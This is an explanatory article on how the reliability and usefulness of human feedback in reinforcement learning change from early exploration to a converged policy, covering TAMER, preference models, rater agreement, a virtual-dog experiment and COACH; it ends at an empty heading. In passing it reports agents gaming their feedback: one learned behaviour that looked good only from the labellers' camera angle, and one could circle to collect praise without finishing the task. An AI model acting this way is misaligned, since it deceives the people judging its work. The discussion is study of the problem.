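# How the quality of human feedback changes as an agent learns, from early exploration to a converged policy

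## What counts as good feedback, and what the phases of training are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take. Usually a programmer writes a formula that scores the program's behaviour. For many tasks nobody can write a good formula, so researchers also train programs on the judgements of people, who watch the behaviour and reward it, punish it or say which of two examples is better. This method is best known for tuning chatbots, but much of the evidence on how people judge comes from simulated robots and video games.

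The behaviour that people judge is close to random at the start of training, and settled and often competent by the end. Whether people judge more reliably at the start or at the end depends on how reliability is measured, because the different measures do not rise and fall together. For example, people may agree with one another more and more while their answers become less correct, or they may give fewer signals without giving worse ones.

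### The training loop

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard vocabulary. The agent is the learning program. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward over a run, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less.

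In a hypothetical example, the agent is a small wheeled robot that has to carry a cup of water from the kitchen sink to the table. Its state is its position and the water level in the cup. Its actions are to move in one of four directions, slowly or fast. A hand-written reward function might score the robot by how much water is left in the cup when it arrives.

In early exploration, the robot picks its actions more or less at random. It moves back and forth beside the sink, bumps into the cupboard and spills most of the water, and it reaches the table only by luck. A person comparing two clips from this phase has to decide which of two failures is better.

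Partway through training, the robot heads for the table in most runs and reaches it in perhaps half. Some runs end against a chair leg instead, so two clips chosen at random often differ in ways that anyone can see.

Later still, the robot takes the same route at the same speed every time, and further training hardly changes its behavior. This is a converged policy, and it may not be the best one. The robot may have settled on taking the corner by the counter at full speed, where it loses a fifth of the water on every trip. A slower turn would save the water, but the robot has stopped trying slower turns. A converged policy can also start changing again when the reward comes from people's feedback, because new feedback can change the reward.

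The same vocabulary covers language models, but "early" in a language-model study refers to a much later point in learning than it does for the robot. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a series of training stages, each of which leaves a saved copy of the model, or checkpoint. Developers may collect the comparisons on a checkpoint that has already learned from written examples, in which case the people who judge its answers never see a phase of random action.

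### Two ways of giving feedback

Evaluative feedback is a person's positive or negative signal about what the agent has just done. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced a system based on this feedback called TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". TAMER assumes that each signal is a label on a recent action in a recent state, and that the person weighed the action's long-term consequences before pressing the key. The program therefore only has to learn to predict the key presses from the state and the action, without working out which of many past actions led to a distant success.

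Whenever a signal arrives, TAMER subtracts its prediction from the signal and shifts the prediction a little to reduce the error. It then takes the action with the highest predicted signal. If the robot's model predicts +0.2 for a fast turn at the corner and the trainer gives −1, the error is −1.2 and the prediction for fast turns drops. After enough such signals, another action has the highest prediction and the robot tries that one. If the model ranks the actions in every state as the trainer would, it yields the same policy even when its predictions differ in size from the trainer's signals.

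People react late, which matters when actions follow one another quickly. Knox and Stone therefore spread each signal over several recent actions, in proportion to the chance that each was its target. In one of their tasks, a simulated car that must rock its way up a hill, an action lasted about 150 milliseconds, and they assumed a reaction time anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a signal arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets a quarter, and the two before that get three eighths each. Even a careful trainer's signal will partly land on actions the trainer did not mean.

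TAMER also assumes that the trainer has a stable opinion to predict, which Knox and Stone themselves doubted. They suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so the same action earns less praise later. They had not tested this, but they chose a learning method that could follow a changing target. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), they again favoured giving recent signals more weight. Some other methods assume policy-dependent feedback, whose sign or size depends on how the agent has been behaving as well as on the action judged.

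In a preference comparison, the person instead watches two short clips, or reads two answers, and says which is better. The program uses many such choices to fit a reward model, usually a neural network that assigns a number to every action in every state. The sum of these numbers over a clip is the clip's score. Suppose the network scores clip A at 3.1 and clip B at 3.4, and the person prefers A. Fitting then raises A's score and lowers B's, by an amount that depends on how improbable the person's choice was under the current scores (the usual formula for that probability is the Bradley-Terry model). A well-fitted network can score clips nobody has watched, and the agent trains with those scores as its reward.

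Labelling and training alternate. In the generic procedure that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, the program first fills a store with random behaviour and draws pairs of clips from it. People label the pairs, the program fits the reward model to the labels, and the policy trains on that model for a while. The program then adds the new policy's behaviour to the store and draws pairs from it for the next round. So people's first labels concern random behaviour, whether or not that is the behaviour they can judge most accurately. Their early labels also affect which clips they see later, because those labels shape the policy that produces the clips.

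Because people are slow and expensive, researchers often replace them with a synthetic labeller, a program that answers the comparisons using a hand-written reward function. The program doesn't tire, and in its usual form its answers always match that function. This makes it convenient to compare human labels against, but the comparison isn't neutral because it treats the reward function as correct.

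### Five measures of quality

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed the literature in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* and condensed its descriptions of feedback quality into seven criteria, including how much effort the feedback takes and how well people can express what they mean. Five narrower measures are the most useful for comparing the start of training with its end.

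Label accuracy is how often a person's label matches a reference answer. In a simulated task, the reference usually comes from the hand-written reward function, and the correct choice is the clip with the higher total reward. Where no such function exists, as in matters of taste, accuracy is not well defined. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024), which measured a language model's labels against a scripted teacher, notes that the script decides purely on total reward, so when two clips are about equally good, its answer may not match what a person or a language model would intend. If near-ties become more common as the policy settles, part of any late fall in accuracy could come from the reference rather than from worse labeling.

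Inter-rater agreement is how often different people give the same label to the same item. The raw share of matching labels makes raters look more consistent than they are, because people who guess also match sometimes. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this, and is 1 when everyone agrees on every item and about 0 when the raters agree no more often than chance. In the invented example below, five people judge four pairs of robot clips from early exploration and four from the converged policy.

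| Phase | Pair | Votes for left clip | Votes for right clip | Clip with more water left | Rater pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 4 | 1 | left | 6 of 10 |
| Early | 2 | 4 | 1 | left | 6 of 10 |
| Early | 3 | 1 | 4 | right | 6 of 10 |
| Early | 4 | 1 | 4 | right | 6 of 10 |
| Late | 5 | 5 | 0 | left | 10 of 10 |
| Late | 6 | 5 | 0 | right | 10 of 10 |
| Late | 7 | 0 | 5 | right | 10 of 10 |
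| Late | 8 | 1 | 4 | left | 6 of 10 |

Five people form ten pairs of raters. When four vote one way and one the other, the six pairs among the four agree. For the early clips the average agreement is therefore 0.6. Half of all the early votes went to the left clip and half to the right, so two votes drawn at random would match with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible above chance:

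κ = (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2

For the late clips, the average agreement is 0.9. Eleven of the twenty votes were for the left clip, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and kappa is 0.395 / 0.495, or about 0.8.

Agreement has risen from 0.2 to 0.8, but label accuracy has fallen from 80 per cent to 55 per cent. Sixteen of the twenty early votes match the reference, compared with eleven of the twenty late ones. One possible explanation is that most people caught the difference in the early clips, though it was hard to see, while in the late clips both robots glide up to the table and people prefer the faster one. In pairs 6 and 8, the faster robot could have spilled its water behind the counter, out of the camera's view. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a similar case from practice, in which an agent learned a behaviour that looked good only from the labellers' camera angle.

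Kappa is also hard to compare between rounds because chance agreement depends on how often raters choose each answer. If all four early pairs had split 4 to 1 in favour of the left clip, the raters would have agreed just as often, but chance agreement would have been 0.68 and kappa −0.25. That case will be rare if the experimenter randomises which clip appears on the left. But many studies also let people answer "equally good" or "cannot tell", and if the share of those answers changes during training, kappa can change even when the raw rate of agreement doesn't.

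Self-consistency is how often a person gives the same item the same label when asked again. It differs from agreement, because two people can each be perfectly consistent and still disagree every time. Metz and colleagues suggest estimating it by asking about the same item repeatedly. Someone who reverses a label after a minute was probably careless. If they reverse it after watching the robot improve for two hours, their standard may have changed, in which case neither answer was a mistake.

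Feedback frequency is the share of opportunities at which a trainer gives any feedback. It applies mainly to evaluative feedback, because in a preference comparison the experimenter decides how many questions to ask. TAMER makes no update when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied with the policy. When Knox and Stone had people teach TAMER to play Tetris, most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game and said they did not think they could make the agent play any better. A count of key presses cannot show whether they were right about the agent or had just given up.

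Usefulness is how good a policy becomes when it trains on the labels. Developers ultimately care about usefulness, which is only loosely related to accuracy. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that people labelling clips of Atari games made mistakes 5 to 10 per cent of the time. Tests with a synthetic labeller, set to err at various rates, indicated that mistakes at this level made little difference in most games but did serious damage in one, Montezuma's Revenge. Equally accurate labels can therefore differ greatly in usefulness. Usefulness also depends on how many labels there are. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a project on text summaries in which leaving out labels that people had given with low confidence generally did not improve the reward model.

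A poor final policy is not by itself evidence of poor feedback, because the learning method can also make poor use of good labels. In their 2014 article, Knox and Stone separate the learning objective, which the agent maximises, from the task objective, which is what the trainer wants done. People tend to give more positive signals than negative ones, so an agent that maximises the sum of all future signals can score higher by going round in circles and collecting praise than by reaching the goal, which ends the run. An agent that maximises only the next signal, as TAMER does, avoids this problem.

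In one experiment, agreement rose while the labels' usefulness for training fell relative to synthetic labels. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) collected labels from a crowd in ten rounds, and kappa, a measure of agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Over the same period, the policies trained on the crowd's labels went from doing better than those trained on synthetic labels to doing worse. Both sets of policies were scored with the reward function that had produced the synthetic labels, which may have favoured the policies trained on those labels, but any such advantage was also present at the start.

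### Three changes that run together

If one of these measures differs between the first and last rounds of labels, the obvious explanation is that the agent's behaviour has changed. Kaufmann and colleagues note that early clips can be very bad or irrelevant to the task, so a person has to compare a bad clip with an irrelevant one. Late clips may both be good and differ in small ways.

The person giving feedback also changes during training. Practice makes people more familiar with the task and the buttons, and can make them more accurate. Fatigue and boredom can make them less accurate, and their preferences can shift as they see more examples. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) advises developers to show people the agent's actual behaviour before asking for preferences, because what people think the agent can do affects which behaviour they prefer. Anyone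 who labels throughout a training run sees that behaviour even if nobody planned it. In their Tetris study, Knox and Stone partly controlled for these changes by letting each trainer practise for two runs and reporting only the third. The amount of practice is harder to control in a crowd. In the study by Metcalf and colleagues, the number of labels per participant ranged from 1 to 1,897.

Less visibly, a selection rule determines which items people judge, and what it selects changes during training. Many systems fit several reward models at once and ask people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. Early in training, the predictions might differ over whether the robot should leave the sink at all, and later over how it should take the corner. Another common rule picks the pairs for which the reward model's predicted preference is closest to 50/50. Kaufmann and colleagues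 point out that these pairs have the most similar scores and so are the hardest for a person to judge. Under that rule, people can face difficult questions in any phase, even when the policy also produces plenty of easy ones.

This is why a simple before-and-after comparison proves little. If raters match the reference on 80 per cent of pairs in the first round and 65 per cent in the last, the clips may have become harder to tell apart, the raters may have tired, or the selection rule may have started choosing more near-ties. Unchanged agreement is also hard to interpret, because a ten-point gain from practice can hide a ten-point loss from harder clips.

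An experimenter can control for some of these changes. If raters see the same old clips in every round, a change in their answers to those clips cannot come from the agent. Using new raters in each round removes the effects of practice and fatigue, though the clips and the selection still change. Including a few randomly drawn pairs alongside the selected ones in every round gives some idea of how much the selection rule contributes. Comparing human with synthetic labels is harder because each set of labels trains its own policy, so from the second round onwards the two labellers judge different clips. Metcalf and colleagues therefore used the first round for their closest comparison, since both labellers had labelled the same pairs in it.

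## What models of human choice predict for early and late training

A before-and-after comparison means more alongside a prediction of what would happen if the agent's behaviour changed and the people judging it did not. The Bradley-Terry model supplies such a prediction. It gives the chance that a person picks the better of two clips as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

where x is the scaled difference in quality. To get x, subtract the worse clip's total reward from the better clip's and multiply the result by a constant, β. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, call β the rationality constant. When β is zero the person picks at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always picking the better clip.

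Kaufmann and colleagues explain the formula by assuming that the person has a definite value for each clip but perceives it with random error, and picks whichever clip seems better at that moment. The larger the difference in value between two clips, the larger the error needed to reverse the choice.

The values of x in the table below are illustrative. If two people judge a pair independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their expected agreement is p² + (1 − p)².

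| Pair | x | Accuracy | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random behaviours | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| One poor, one competent | 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Two nearly optimal behaviours | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

If both clips come from the current policy, the model predicts that reliability will be low at the start of training, high in the middle and low again at the end. Reliability in the middle depends on how often an easy pair turns up. Suppose the cup-carrying robot reaches the table in 2 per cent of its runs early on, 50 per cent midway and 95 per cent at the end. Let x be 0.2 for two failures, 3 for a failure and a success, and 0.4 for two successes. A random pair contains one failure and one success 4 per cent of the time early on, 50 per cent midway and about 10 per cent at the end. Average accuracy therefore rises from 57 per cent early on to 76 per cent midway, then falls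 to 63 per cent at the end.

This rise and fall does not depend on the exact formula, because any curve that rises with x puts the three pairs in the same order. Kaufmann and colleagues also describe a linear version, in which the chance of picking the better clip is (1 + x)/2, up to a maximum of 1. It gives 60 per cent for the two random behaviours, 100 per cent for the poor and competent pair, and 70 per cent for the two nearly optimal ones.

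The model also implies that accuracy and agreement on a given pair rise and fall together. It therefore cannot explain a case like the earlier robot example, in which agreement rose while accuracy fell.

### Pairs from the current policy and pairs from a store

Many programs draw the pairs for their questions from a store of past behaviour, not just from the current policy. In the procedure Lee and colleagues tested, the program empties this store after each round if the learning method can use only fresh experience. With other methods, the store keeps growing, so late in training a person may have to compare last week's crash with today's smooth delivery.

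The next table uses the same invented robot. In the store columns, the store holds equal amounts of behaviour from every phase so far.

| Phase | Accuracy, current policy | Agreement, current policy | Accuracy, store | Agreement, store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 57% | 52% | 57% | 52% |
| Midway | 76% | 71% | 71% | 66% |
| Late | 63% | 56% | 76% | 71% |

When pairs are drawn from a store of past behavior, reliability rises throughout training, because half of the late pairs still compare a failure with a success. This could explain the steady rise in agreement that Metcalf and colleagues found in their crowd study, even if the raters did not change.

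These easier questions may be less useful, however. A person can see at once that a smooth delivery beats a crash into the cupboard, but a robot that no longer goes near the cupboard has little to learn from the answer. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem with a simulated agent that had to cross a ten-by-ten square to a goal. When they drew pairs of clips from the store at random, or chose the pairs on which several reward models' predictions differed most, most of the clips showed places that the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned better when the questions covered only recent behaviour. In simulated walking tasks, drawing 20 or 50 per cent of the questions from the whole store made the results worse.

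That result concerns usefulness and may not hold everywhere. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Eberhard and others in which choosing pairs by the reward models' disagreement worked better than choosing them by recency alone.

### How much a label teaches

A reliable label can also provide little information because the answer was obvious. Statisticians measure how informative a label is with Fisher information, which is high when a small change in the unknown quantity would noticeably change the chance of each answer. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the formula for comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model.

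In the simplest case the reward model has one unknown weight, w, such as the value of each centilitre of water left in the cup. If two clips differ by d centilitres, then x = wd, and the information in the label is d²p(1 − p). For a given weight, this is proportional to

x²p(1 − p)

The x² term is small when the clips are nearly the same, since the person is about equally likely to pick either one whatever the weight is. If the clips are very different, the person will pick the better one for almost any positive weight, so the p(1 − p) term is small.

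The product peaks at about 0.44 near x = 2.4, where the person picks the better clip 92 per cent of the time. It is 0.41 for the poor and competent pair, 0.04 for the two nearly optimal behaviours and 0.01 for the two random ones. About 44 labels on the random pair would therefore give as much information about the weight as one label at the peak. For a pair with x = 6, the person picks the better clip more than 99 per cent of the time, but each label gives about a fifth of the peak information.

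Shen and colleagues tested eight rules for choosing which pairs of answers to label, using three language models and two datasets. Two rules from classical experimental design gave the best and most stable results. The rule the researchers favour selects pairs that differ in many ways but where the outcome is still uncertain.

The best pair is different if the goal is only to measure the gap between two particular clips, not to learn something that carries over to others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that a choice gives the most information about the gap when it is 50/50. A near-tie still takes many labels to settle, because the measurement has to be precise enough to tell a small positive gap from a small negative one. By Xing's lower bound, identifying the better clip with at most a 5 per cent chance of error takes at least 82 labels when x is 0.2 and at least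 21 when x is 0.4. When x is 3, one label can be enough.

### The early plateau

A similar argument applies to evaluative feedback, even if the person never makes a mistake. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Group, 2020) considers a person who judges only clear cases of success and failure. An untrained agent almost always fails, so the person gives the same signal almost every time. If the agent succeeds once in a thousand trials, the person has to watch about a thousand before giving any positive feedback.

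The group describes this in terms of entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the signals are. A signal cannot carry more information about the behaviour than its own entropy, which is one bit per trial at a success rate of one in two and about 0.011 bits at one in a thousand. The group discusses only early training, but the same limit applies late in training. An agent that succeeds in 999 trials out of 1,000 earns praise almost every time, so each signal again carries at most about 0.011 bits.

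Comparisons help somewhat, because a person can still say which of two failures was less bad. The group accepts this but expects learning to stall anyway, because early improvements are too small to notice. A more serious problem is that an agent early in training rarely reaches the situations in which a competent agent spends its time. While the cup-carrying robot is still stuck by the sink, nobody can give it feedback on how to take the corner by the counter. The robot must reach the corner often to learn to take it well, but reaching it often already requires most of the skill. The group therefore recommends first training an agent to imitate people, and collecting human judgements only once it succeeds reasonably often.

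This is a theoretical argument about how much early feedback can teach, and it doesn't establish whether early labels are wrong. Lee and colleagues describe the plateau as a drawback because earlier preference-based methods needed many questions before they showed any progress. They attribute this to the random policy, which covers few situations and does nothing coherent, so a teacher "can not convey much meaningful information". Their own agents first spend 10,000 or 32,000 steps, depending on the method, learning to visit situations unlike those they have already seen. These agents are therefore no longer acting at random when the teacher answers the first question, though they have had no feedback on the task.

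### Where people may depart from the model

The value x = 0.2 for two random clips assumes that people can see a small difference in quality. If they see nothing they can interpret, one person might judge by the number of bumps and another by the distance from the table. Each would give the same answer if asked again, but they would often disagree with each other. The Bradley-Terry model treats one person's answers on two occasions as being as independent as two people's answers, so it predicts that self-consistency and agreement would both be 0.51. High self-consistency with low agreement on early pairs would therefore suggest that people are judging by their own standards.

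Late in training, the remaining differences may be large but still hard to notice. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the two options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. In Xing's model, an attention multiplier, which can vary from pair to pair, scales the true gap between the options. A second term adds any bias unrelated to that gap, such as a preference for one format.

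Suppose one clip from late training is better than another by 3 because the robot in the second clip spilled its water behind the counter. If attention is 0.1, the person's effective x is only 0.3 and accuracy is 57 per cent, so the labels look just like those for a near-tie. Now suppose the robot that spilled was also faster, and its speed biases people towards it by 2. The effective x becomes −1.7. Only 15 per cent of people pick the better clip, but two raters agree 74 per cent of the time. This version of the model does allow agreement to rise while accuracy falls.

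Differences between people can be as large as the predicted differences between phases. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Sensitivity to the same physical difference varied sixfold between participants. At a difference of one level, the formula gives the least sensitive person an accuracy of 61 per cent and the most sensitive 94 per cent. Tilted bars are simpler than robot behaviour, and the measure does not separate attention from eyesight and effort. Even so, if the group of raters changes between the first and last rounds, accuracy could shift a great deal even if the clips do not change. Participants took an average of 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences, so response times may help to show how hard a pair was to judge.

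The formula is also based on the assumption that people compare total reward. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Knox and others proposed in a 2024 article that people instead judge regret, or how far each decision fell short of the best available. Suppose the robot earns more reward at each step the closer it is to the table. One clip shows it drifting away from a spot beside the table, and another shows it heading straight for the table from the sink. The first clip may have the higher total reward, but someone judging by regret will prefer the second.

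This changes the prediction for both early and late training. Two early clips with equally low total reward can contain decisions of visibly different quality, so early pairs may be easier to judge than the usual model suggests. Late clips may all contain good decisions but differ in total reward because one starts nearer the table. A person may see such a pair as a tie, which would lower the measured accuracy against a synthetic labeller. People may also credit the robot for what it seemed to be trying to do, though that impression would be false early on, when its actions are random.

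### Simulated teachers that err

B-Pref implements some of these departures in code. It is a benchmark for comparing learning methods on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Lee and colleagues start from an error-free synthetic labeller and change one thing about it at a time. The last column below gives the change over training that each rule implies; Lee and colleagues did not measure these changes.

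| Teacher | Rule | Expected change during training |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Follows the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 | Depends on the gap in reward units |
| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of its answers | None |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if even the better clip scores below a threshold | Falls or rises, depending on where the clips come from |
| Tying | Answers "equal" if the scores differ by less than a threshold | Usually rises |
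| Short-sighted | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one | Unclear |

The mistaken teacher is equally reliable throughout training. If people's lapses work this way, they reduce accuracy most where labels would otherwise be most accurate. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a related formula in which a person follows the Bradley-Terry model 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random. This lowers accuracy from 95 to 91 per cent for the poor and competent pair, but by only half a percentage point for the two random behaviours.

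Lee and colleagues set the thresholds for skipping and tying at a tenth of the current policy's average total reward per clip, so both rise as the agent collects more reward. *RIME* (2024) uses the same rule and setting for ties. For example, suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps and a clip lasts 50. An early policy that collects a reward of 20 per run averages 1 per clip, so the threshold is 0.1. By the time the final policy collects 900 per run, the average is 45 per clip and the threshold is 4.5.

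The tying teacher therefore distinguishes two early clips worth 1.0 and 0.8 but treats two late clips worth 45 and 43 as equal. The noisy teacher is less reliable on the early pair, where it picks the better clip only 55 per cent of the time because the gap is 0.2. It picks the better late clip 88 per cent of the time because the gap is 2. Which teacher is more like a person depends on whether people notice absolute or relative differences, and the benchmark does not settle that. Lee and colleagues chose a moving threshold because reward scales differ between tasks, so its resemblance to the rising standards that Knox and Stone suspected in human trainers is not evidence for those standards.

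The teacher skips many pairs early in training if a few lucky clips earn nearly all the reward. If 95 per cent of clips earn nothing, it skips about 90 per cent of pairs, because neither clip in them earns any reward. Once the policy has converged and earns a steady reward, the teacher has little reason to skip pairs of new clips. But if the store still holds old clips, the teacher becomes more likely to skip pairs of those, because the threshold rises during training. Two early clips worth 1 each pass the early threshold but fall far below the late one.

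With clips of 50 steps, the short-sighted teacher puts about 65 per cent of the weight on the last ten. This weighting matters less if the policy has settled into steady behaviour, because the last steps then resemble the rest. It can still reverse a preference late in training when the clips are nearly equal, or when the one important event, such as the spill at the corner, comes early in the clip.

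The two learning methods that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well with teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties, and often badly with teachers that chose noisily or made mistakes. On a four-legged walking task, a teacher that could skip or declare a tie was more useful than one that always picked the better clip. Selecting the pairs that the reward models were least certain about produced more ties on that task, and also better policies. Hard pairs can therefore still be useful if the teacher can decline to choose, but a person forced to choose between them gives a nearly random label.

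Lee and colleagues also varied the timing of the questions while keeping the total number fixed. They asked either twice or half as many in the first session as under an even schedule. In most tasks this made little difference to the final policy. The teacher in this test never made an error and the agents had already practised exploring, so the result is weak evidence about feedback from fallible people watching random behaviour.

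## Experiments that show the same behaviour after different histories

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person's chance of picking the better of two clips does not depend on what they watched beforehand. To test whether history matters, an experimenter can show different groups different histories, then show everyone the same behaviour. The agent has to follow a script, because an agent that learned from its trainer would soon behave differently for each one.

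### The virtual dog

For *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020), a thesis by one of the co-authors, describes the layout as a grid with two rows and five columns. The dog started one square to the right of the bottom left corner, the yellow square was in the bottom right corner, and two green squares lay between them.

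A "good" dog went up, along the top row and down to the goal, in five steps. An "alright" dog first stepped left, away from the goal, and then took the top row, for a total of seven steps. A "bad" dog walked straight across the green squares.

The experimenters randomly assigned people to three groups. They told one group that its dog was already bad at the task because of earlier training, another that its dog was alright, and the third that its dog was good, and showed examples. Participants then watched three runs and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50. The slider's labels included praise and treats at one end, and scolding and a mild electric shock at the other. Zero meant doing nothing.

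The ratings had no effect on the dog. In the first two runs it behaved as the experimenters had described, and in the third run every dog behaved in the "alright" way. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the ratings of the third run's first step, a step to the left that was the same for everyone.

| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
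| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05, one-sided |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01, two-sided |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05, one-sided |

These numbers measure the sign and size of evaluative feedback. They do not measure accuracy, because the experiment had no reference answer.

Only the group that had watched a bad dog gave the step a positive average rating. Their ratings differed from those of each of the other two groups (p < 0.01 for both, corrected for multiple tests), while the "alright" and "good" groups did not differ reliably from each other. The gap between the "bad" and "alright" groups is 28 points, or about 1.2 standard deviations, a large effect.

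The evidence that a bad history makes people praise the step is weaker than the evidence that it raises their ratings. The positive mean is significant only in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09. The mean is also far below the median, so some people in this group must have punished the step while most rewarded it. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

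Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as an agent improves, but trainers would also give less feedback as they got tired. Fatigue cannot explain the result with the dog, because all three groups rated dogs for the same number of runs. Participants were randomly assigned to the histories, so the history must have caused the difference between the groups.

These experiments don't show how large the difference would be in real training. The experimenters told people how good their dog was, but a real trainer has to work that out by watching. The dog also switched from one fixed behaviour to another between two runs, whereas a learning agent usually improves in small and uneven steps. People whose dog had ignored two runs of scolding may have been reacting partly to its stubbornness, and they might have rated the same step less harshly if the agent had responded to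 them.

Wang's thesis reports the same data, so it adds detail about the design but is not a replication.

### Feedback relative to the current policy

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows its current policy from state s onward, which is the average of the Q values weighted by how often the agent chooses each action. An action therefore has a positive advantage if it is better than the agent's average behaviour in that state.

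Suppose the cup-carrying robot can take the corner by the counter at a fast, medium or slow speed, with Q values of 0, 5 and 10. For simplicity, assume the robot behaves the same way after the corner whichever speed it chose, so the three values stay fixed while it learns.

| Policy at the corner | V | Feedback for fast | Feedback for medium | Feedback for slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always fast | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
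| Random | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Almost always medium | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Almost always slow | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The same medium turn earns +5 while the robot almost always takes the worst action, and −5 once its usual behaviour has improved and it almost always takes the best one.

Praise also shrinks as the robot takes an action more often. If the robot takes the medium turn with probability p and the fast turn otherwise, V is 5p and the feedback for a medium turn is 5 − 5p. That is 2.5 when the robot takes the medium turn half the time, 0.5 when it takes it nine times in ten, and zero when it always takes it. A trainer who follows this rule will therefore give no feedback once the policy converges, even if it converges on the medium turn. The slow turn would still receive +5, but the robot no longer tries it, so the trainer cannot praise it.

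Animal trainers learn to give feedback of this kind deliberately. MacGlashan and colleagues list three strategies that trainers use: praising less as the animal adopts a behaviour, varying the strength of the feedback with the size of the improvement, and rewarding an imperfect behaviour at first but punishing it later. Feedback that equals the advantage has all three properties.

The model also predicts that praise and punishment balance in every phase of training, and that only their size shrinks as the policy settles. This is because the average advantage of an agent's actions is exactly zero when it follows its policy, a fact that *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses in a proof. For the random robot, for example, the feedback is −5, 0 or +5 with equal probability. Real trainers usually give more praise than punishment, so the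 model is at best an approximation.

The dog experiment supports only part of the model. People gave the lowest average rating, −18.3, to the dog that kept behaving in the "alright" way. That dog has an advantage of zero, so under the model it should have been rated higher than a dog that got worse. Perhaps people combined two standards. They may have punished the step to the left because it makes the route two squares longer than it needs to be, but been more forgiving if they had just watched a dog trample the green squares. Wang suggests that trainers become disappointed when an agent stays at the same level for a long time, and start to punish behaviour they used to accept. Both explanations are consistent with policy-dependent feedback, but neither gives the exact values of the advantage function.

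### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), a learning algorithm based on this model. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates whether each step went better or worse than expected. COACH replaces the critic with the trainer's feedback.

After each signal f, COACH changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, by

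Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of the action the agent took, the gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move θ to make that action more likely, and α sets the size of the step. Praise makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by the probability gives rare actions a larger adjustment per signal, to compensate for the agent trying them less often.

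Suppose the robot chooses among its three speeds at random, takes the slow turn and earns +5. With α = 0.1 and a softmax policy, which turns a score for each action into a probability, the probability of a slow turn rises from 33 to 45 per cent.

If the feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH converges to a local optimum. The trainer cannot see the agent's policy and has to estimate it from the agent's actions. This is harder in early exploration, when the trainer can learn little from a few steps about what the agent tends to do.

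In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) extended COACH to neural networks. Their agent, Deep COACH, learned tasks in Minecraft from screen images and 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. In theory, the agent should pick its actions at random according to their probabilities. The researchers found that this produced mixed sequences of actions that a trainer could not easily judge, so they made the agent always take its most probable action, even though this gave up some of the theory's guarantees.

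Deep COACH also stores feedback and reuses it many times, which is a problem when the feedback depended on the agent's policy at the time. When it reuses an old signal, it multiplies the adjustment by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. This corrects for the change in how often the agent takes the action, but the signal keeps its sign. If a trainer praised the medium turn when the robot always turned fast, that praise still counts as praise after the robot has learned the slow turn.

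### How praise can make a robot unlearn

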